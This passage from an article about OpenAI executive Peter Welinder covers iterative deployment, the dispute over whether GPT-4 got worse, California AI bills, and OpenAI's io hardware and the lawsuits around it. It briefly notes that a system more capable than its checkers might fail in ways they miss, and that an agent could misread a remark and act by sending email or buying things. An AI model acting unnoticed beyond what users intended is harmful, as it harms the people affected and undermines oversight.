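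Welinder told Karayev that something close to artificial general intelligence (AGI) was likely by the end of the decade, though he stressed the uncertainty. OpenAI defined AGI as an autonomous system that does economically valuable work at a human level. On the podcast, Welinder put the first signs of superintelligence at around 2030, according to TubeGraph.

Releasing models early was meant to prepare for this. He argued that a company has to learn how to decide whether a model is safe to release and what to do when something goes wrong, and that it cannot wait until AGI exists to start learning. As evidence that OpenAI could also be patient, he cited GPT-4, which the company had held back for almost half a year to study its possible harms.

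The most dangerous failures may not occur while the stakes are low, which is a problem for this approach. A company can see spam and biased text and correct them after release. But a system that is better at its work than the people checking it might fail in ways they don't notice or that nobody can reverse. Ouyang and colleagues partly conceded this, acknowledging that improving current models did not directly address the problems that arise only with superhuman ones. They replied that work on real systems, unlike work on imagined ones, shows which methods succeed, and that several proposals for controlling superhuman AI include RLHF.

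That is a good argument for practising on weaker systems, but it doesn't establish that the lessons will carry over. RLHF relies on people recognising the better answer, which becomes harder as models improve. Public releases can also speed up competition, leaving everyone less time to apply what OpenAI learns from them. Welinder told Karayev that ChatGPT had gained over a million users within a week of its launch in November 2022, and that large companies then adopted the technology quickly for fear of falling behind.

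### Had GPT-4 become "dumber"?

Constant correction also means that customers depend on a product that keeps changing. In the early summer of 2023, many users complained that GPT-4, released that March, had got worse. Some suspected OpenAI of weakening it to save money. On 13 July Welinder answered on Twitter, "No, we haven't made GPT-4 dumber." He wrote that each new version was smarter than the last, and suggested that people who used it more heavily were noticing faults that had been there all along. The Decoder's *OpenAI* quotes the post in full and adds that he asked users for examples of answers that had got worse.

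Within days, three researchers at Stanford and Berkeley published *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which compared the March and June versions of GPT-4, both available through the API. In the most quoted result, the share of 500 prime numbers that GPT-4 correctly called prime fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, as Scientific American reported in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

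The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out in Normal Tech's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that every number in the test was prime, so a program that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. They tried 500 composite numbers (products of smaller numbers) and found that the March version labeled nearly all of them prime, while the June version labeled nearly all of them composite. In their view, both versions were guessing and only the guess had changed. They also objected that the study had marked code as a failure if it came with any extra text, without checking whether the code was correct.

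Chen and colleagues revised the paper in October. They added 500 composite numbers and several new tasks, and ran the code again with the extra text removed.

| Task | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Telling primes from composites | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Counting "happy" numbers | 83.6% | 35.2% |
| Code that runs exactly as delivered | 52% | 10% |
| The same code without the extra text | 52% | 70% |
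| US medical licensing questions | 86.6% | 82.4% |
| Questions that require several searches | 1.2% | 37.8% |

The 84% need not reflect real skill, because a very simple rule does as well. The rule calls a number composite if it is even or ends in 5, and prime otherwise. It gets all the primes right and about two-thirds of the composites in the range the researchers used, which comes to 84% on an equal mix. Narayanan and Kapoor had left out numbers with small factors, which probably explains why the March version did so much worse in their test. The revised result is therefore compatible with their view that the model was not really checking for divisors.

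The coding result supports Welinder's position. The June version wrote better code, but wrapped it in formatting marks that made it fail when another program ran it directly.

The result for happy numbers is harder to explain away. A number is happy if repeatedly adding the squares of its digits eventually gives 1. For example, 13 gives 1 + 9 = 10, and then 1 + 0 = 1. Chen and colleagues asked the model how many happy numbers lay in a short range and told it to reason step by step. In March it wrote out its working, using more than 2,000 characters on average. In June it gave only an answer of about ten characters, which was usually wrong.

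Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish what a model can do from what it does when asked, and by that distinction Welinder was largely right. The study does not show that GPT-4 had lost an ability. But his explanation for the complaints was incomplete, because the model's behaviour had changed a great deal, and instructions that had worked in March no longer worked in June. For someone with a product built on those instructions, the effect was much the same as a worse model. According to DailyAI, OpenAI acknowledged a week after his post that performance on some tasks might have got worse even though most measures had improved.

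### SB 1047 and Anduril

Welinder said in 2023 that governments should keep track of the largest training runs. The following year California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have regulated them. It would have applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut the model down, hire an outside auditor every year and report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. The state could have sued a developer whose failure to comply led to a catastrophe, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack. OpenAI opposed the bill, arguing that such rules should come from the federal government.

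Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. Welinder welcomed the veto in a post that compared premature regulation to premature optimization. Premature optimization means speeding up parts of a program before knowing which parts are slow, which wastes effort and makes the program harder to change. Similarly, rules written before anyone understands the dangers could address the wrong problems and be hard to correct.

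Newsom's reasoning only partly overlapped with this. He objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost, whether or not anyone used them for something risky. But he agreed with its sponsor, State Senator Scott Wiener, that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. Wiener said the veto left companies that build extremely powerful technology without binding restrictions. Supporters argued that the bill mostly required safety testing that the leading developers had already promised.

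The comparison with programming is weakest for the disasters the bill was about, because a programmer can easily speed up a slow program later but nobody can undo mass casualties. Welinder had argued on the podcast that safeguards have to exist before AGI does. His two positions are compatible if he wanted governments to be informed but not yet to give orders. The law California eventually passed, SB 53, is closer to that approach. Newsom signed it in September 2025. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. It does not require outside audits or a means of shutting models down.

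In December 2024, OpenAI announced a partnership with Anduril, an American maker of drones and other weapons, to improve systems that defend against drone attacks. Welinder publicly defended the partnership in a post. OpenAI's usage rules had prohibited military uses of its models outright until January 2024.

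## New products and the hardware division, 2024 to 2026

The exact date Welinder stopped running product and partnerships is unclear. He still had that title in May 2023, when Karayev interviewed him. On 10 June 2024 OpenAI (2024) announced that Kevin Weil, a former product executive at Instagram and Twitter, was joining as chief product officer. Weil was to lead the team that turned research into products for consumers, developers and businesses, which was much of what Welinder had been doing. The change therefore likely happened in June 2024, but this is unconfirmed because the announcement does not mention Welinder.

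Accounts of his job since then differ. Some give his title as head of new ventures and others as vice president of "new product explorations", but neither title has a firm start date. In June 2025, a year after Weil's appointment, press reports still called him vice president of product. By February 2026 he was vice president and general manager. That title is the best attested, because a federal judge gave it when quoting his sworn statement. The latest evidence of his role is his profile on X, formerly Twitter, which read "Devices @OpenAI" in June 2026.

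These titles may conflict less than they seem to, because a reporter could easily shorten "new product explorations" to "product". It remains uncertain whether he kept any responsibility for OpenAI's existing products after Weil arrived.

### The purchase of io

On 21 May 2025 OpenAI announced that it was buying io, Ive's hardware startup. The price, just under $6.5 billion according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI forges deal with iPhone designer Jony Ive to make AI-enabled devices*, made it OpenAI's largest acquisition so far. OpenAI already owned 23% of io under a 2024 agreement. Press reports at the time said about 55 io staff would join OpenAI and report to Welinder. The purchase closed in July.

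The reporting line doesn't show who makes which decisions. Ive's design firm, LoveFrom, took on design and creative work across OpenAI and io. Tang Tan, an io co-founder who had led the design of the Apple Watch, is OpenAI's chief hardware officer. Two months before the announcement, an outside entrepreneur proposed working together, and Altman replied that he would have to ask Ive, who was "driving" the launch. Welinder's title of general manager suggests he handles the business side. His sworn statement, which deals with the product's name and marketing, is consistent with this. None of these sources credits him with designing or engineering the device.

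### The dispute with iyO

The entrepreneur was Jason Rugolo, chief executive of iyO, a startup developing a voice-controlled computer worn in the ear. iyO later sued over the name "io". The court papers and published emails are the main evidence of Welinder's hardware work.

Rugolo had approached the people behind io in 2022, when he pitched his idea to LoveFrom and to an investment firm run by Altman and his brothers. Both declined. In *The techie who allegedly showed Sam Altman and Jony Ive a drawing* (O'Brien, 2025), he says he had demonstrated his work to at least seven people. On 4 March 2025 he asked Altman for $10 million. Altman turned him down the same day, saying he was working on "something competitive" called io.

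On 1 May, Welinder and Tan met Rugolo to try the earpiece, which failed repeatedly, according to BGR's *Io's Mysterious ChatGPT Device Won't Be A Wearable*. 9to5Mac's *OpenAI vs. iyO* quotes OpenAI's version of the meeting, in which Tan went as a courtesy to a former mentor and refused to sign a confidentiality agreement because he did not want io to receive iyO's secrets. In this version, Rugolo offered to sell him iyO for $200 million after the others left the room. Four days later, Rugolo suggested a joint developer kit.

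Rugolo wrote to Altman again on 23 May, two days after the io announcement. He complained of trouble over the names and asked whether OpenAI was serious about bringing iyO in. Welinder advised against it in an email to Altman that day. He didn't "think there's a fit", called iyO's device "very orthogonal to ours" and said it "doesn't really work yet". Altman published the exchange a month later, as The Verge reported in *Sam Altman takes his ‘io’ trademark battle public* (2025).

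The email is fairly good evidence of why OpenAI turned iyO down, because Welinder wrote it more than two weeks before iyO sued. It is weaker evidence that the two companies were not competitors, since Altman had called io competitive in March and Altman chose which emails to publish.

iyO filed its suit on 9 June. It alleged that OpenAI had known about its brand since at least 2022 and used a name that sounds the same anyway, and that the confusion had scared off investors. It also said it had shared information about its device while trying to recruit Evans Hankey, an Apple designer who later co-founded io. Hankey testified that Rugolo had neither named his company nor mentioned AI during their call. Altman testified that he and Ive chose "io" in the summer of 2023 as short for "input/output". OpenAI added that it was at least a year from selling anything.

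Judge Trina Thompson issued a temporary restraining order against the name on 20 June, and OpenAI removed the name from its website. Altman called the suit "silly", and iyO's general counsel replied that federal judges don't issue restraining orders over silly claims (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman fires back at ‘silly’ lawsuit*). The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals upheld the order in December (*IYO, Inc. v. IO Products, Inc*, 2025).

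In an ordinary trademark case, a newcomer trades on the name of an established brand. The legal theory here is "reverse confusion", in which people assume that a smaller, older company's products come from a more famous newcomer, so OpenAI's fame counts against it. The appeals court noted that the names differ by one letter and sound identical. It also found the products related, because both companies described theirs as a replacement for traditional computers and a more natural way to use AI. Welinder considered the devices "orthogonal", but devices that work quite differently can still appeal to the same buyer for the same reason.

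### Welinder's sworn statement

On 9 February 2026 OpenAI asked Thompson to move a hearing on a longer-lasting injunction from April to January 2027, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Asks Injunction Hearing Delay, Says It Dropped ‘Io’ Name* (2026). Welinder said in a supporting sworn statement that OpenAI had reviewed its product names after the purchase closed and had decided not to use "io" or "IYO" in naming, advertising, marketing or selling any AI hardware. OpenAI also told the court that it would not ship the first device before the end of February 2027, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Drops ‘io’ Branding for Planned AI Hardware* (2026). Welinder added that OpenAI had not yet created any packaging or marketing materials.

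Thompson refused the postponement in March because OpenAI had waited more than six months after the acquisition to ask for it. At the hearing on 14 April she called the request a "red flag", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s ‘io’ Move Is ‘Red Flag’ in Trademark Suit, Judge Says* (2026). OpenAI wanted a date only about a month before the device might go on sale.

Thompson granted the injunction on 23 April. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) sets out her reasons. A company that voluntarily stops a disputed practice can end that part of a case only by making it "absolutely clear" that the practice won't resume. Thompson found Welinder's statement insufficient; it recorded a decision that OpenAI could later reverse.

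Thompson had other grounds for doubt. OpenAI had stopped using the name only after iyO sued. An entity called Weynorth Limited had also filed eight applications to trademark similar names for computer hardware. When iyO asked for documents about Weynorth, OpenAI objected without saying whether it was connected to Weynorth. At the hearing, OpenAI told Thompson that Weynorth's applications had lapsed four days earlier, but she declined to consider this because OpenAI had raised it too late.

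Thompson quoted an earlier ruling that if defendants sincerely intend not to infringe, "the injunction harms them little". iyO can now rely on a court order instead of OpenAI's word, but the order is not a finding that Welinder lied.

iyO's evidence included a survey in which 62.3% of respondents confused the two brands. Some people give answers that suggest confusion whatever name they see, so such surveys also question a control group. Subtracting the control group's result left 24%, which implies that about 38% of that group also appeared confused. iyO argued that 15% is usually enough to show confusion.

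OpenAI objected that the survey left out the company's name and logo, and that over 35% of respondents had household incomes below $50,000, which made them unlikely to buy a thousand-dollar device. These objections are reasonable, but OpenAI had not run its own survey. Thompson did not rule on the survey's method and counted the evidence slightly in iyO's favour. She found that six of the eight factors courts use to judge confusion favoured iyO and two were neutral.

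iyO had meanwhile added a more serious accusation. Its amended complaint of 13 March 2026 alleges that one of its engineers, Dan Sargent, downloaded confidential design files and gave Tan access to them, according to 9to5Mac's *iyO amends lawsuit against OpenAI’s io, now alleges trade secret theft*. It says Tan examined internal documents and product samples at a dinner in San Francisco in June 2024, and that the material sped up io's work by "nearly a decade". Tan had given a different account the year before. He said he had talked to an iyO engineer who was frustrated and looking for a job, and had concluded that iyO was selling "vaporware", a product that does not exist or work as advertised.

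The figure of nearly a decade is iyO's estimate. Drawings of an earpiece seem unlikely to save that much time on a device that is not worn. But io was interested in earpieces, since one of its engineers testified that it bought at least 30 different headphones around March 2025. iyO makes the trade-secret claims against Tan and an OpenAI company, and Welinder is not a defendant in any part of the case. The trial is due to start in January 2028.

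### Apple's lawsuit

On 10 July 2026 Apple also sued OpenAI, io Products, Tan and Chang Liu, an engineer who, like Tan, used to work at Apple (Law360, *Apple Alleges OpenAI, Ex-Employees Took Trade Secrets*; South China Morning Post, *Apple sues OpenAI for stealing trade secrets*, 2026). Welinder is not a defendant. Apple alleges a coordinated scheme to use its confidential information to speed up OpenAI's move into hardware, and called OpenAI's hardware business "rotten to its core" (Fortune, 2026). Tan had spent about 25 years at Apple and had run the iPhone's design team.

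OpenAI says it knows of no evidence that the complaint has merit. In August it published emails and messages that it said undercut Apple's claims. They included an exchange in which Apple's outside lawyer contacted the wrong person (Vivek, 2026, *Apple’s OpenAI lawsuit just tripped over an embarrassing wrong-recipient email*).

In October a judge told OpenAI to hand over some documents on a faster schedule and called Apple's concerns about the preservation of evidence "well-taken", according to Law360's *Apple Gets Expedited OpenAI Discovery In Trade Secret Case*. The judge did not decide whether anyone had stolen trade secrets.

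OpenAI in turn alleged that a former employee had sent more than 100 files about an unreleased device to personal accounts and pitched the device to Apple, as Stanciuc reported in *OpenAI says ex-employee took device files before returning to Apple* (2026). OpenAI asked for time to investigate and perhaps file counterclaims. By 23 October the defendants in Apple's suit had agreed to a forensic inspection, according to The Dispute Index's *Apple sues OpenAI over trade secrets taken by former employees* (2026).

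### The planned device

When they announced the purchase of io, Altman and Ive said they would show their work in 2026. Altman called a prototype "the coolest piece of technology that the world will have ever seen". Most of what OpenAI has disclosed since then came out because of the iyO case. Tan testified in June 2025 that the prototype was not an in-ear device or a wearable. TechRepublic reports that the February 2026 filing described an early prototype as a screenless desktop object that works with a phone and a laptop. These statements cover only the first product, and 9to5Mac suspected from their careful wording that an in-ear device would follow.

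Bloomberg has reported most of the other details, and other outlets have repeated them. In July 2026, *OpenAI’s First Device Is a Screenless Smart Speaker That Moves* (Mitchell, 2026) summarised Bloomberg's description of a portable speaker with a camera and other sensors, meant to be a "humanlike AI companion". In August, TechSpot's *OpenAI's mysterious ChatGPT device is a $300+ doughnut-shaped smart speaker* (2026) added details of its shape, price and moving parts. If the reports are right, Welinder is again working on something close to robotics, though the device is much simpler than the robot hand.

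According to the latest report, *OpenAI’s Mysterious Physical Product Is Reportedly Dots-Based* (Pearl, December 2026), the device will come out in 2027 and be built around Dots. Dots are OpenAI's personal agents, programs that can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects (*OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, Fortune, December 2026). Court papers support the claims that the device has no screen and sits on a desk. The claims that it has a camera, moves and is linked to Dots come from press reports.

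*OpenAI Just Launched Its First Hardware Product* (Gil, 2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI released the Codex Micro, a $230 keypad for controlling its coding agent, made with the keyboard company Work Louder. The release came seven months before the earliest shipping date OpenAI had given the court, so that date evidently applied only to the device from Ive's team.

A camera in the home raises privacy problems that a chatbot on a phone mostly avoids. The owner can accept OpenAI's terms, but a visitor may not know that the device has a camera. The risk to privacy depends on whether the camera runs all the time, whether images leave the device, and whether OpenAI keeps them or trains models on them. OpenAI has not published these details. Connecting the device to Dots would add another risk, because an agent could misunderstand a remark and send an email or buy something in response.

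Welinder does not appear to have responded publicly to concerns about the camera. His case for iterative deployment is harder to apply to this device. OpenAI can withdraw a faulty model within days and could restrict the camera through a software update, but neither step would undo a leak of recordings from someone's living room.
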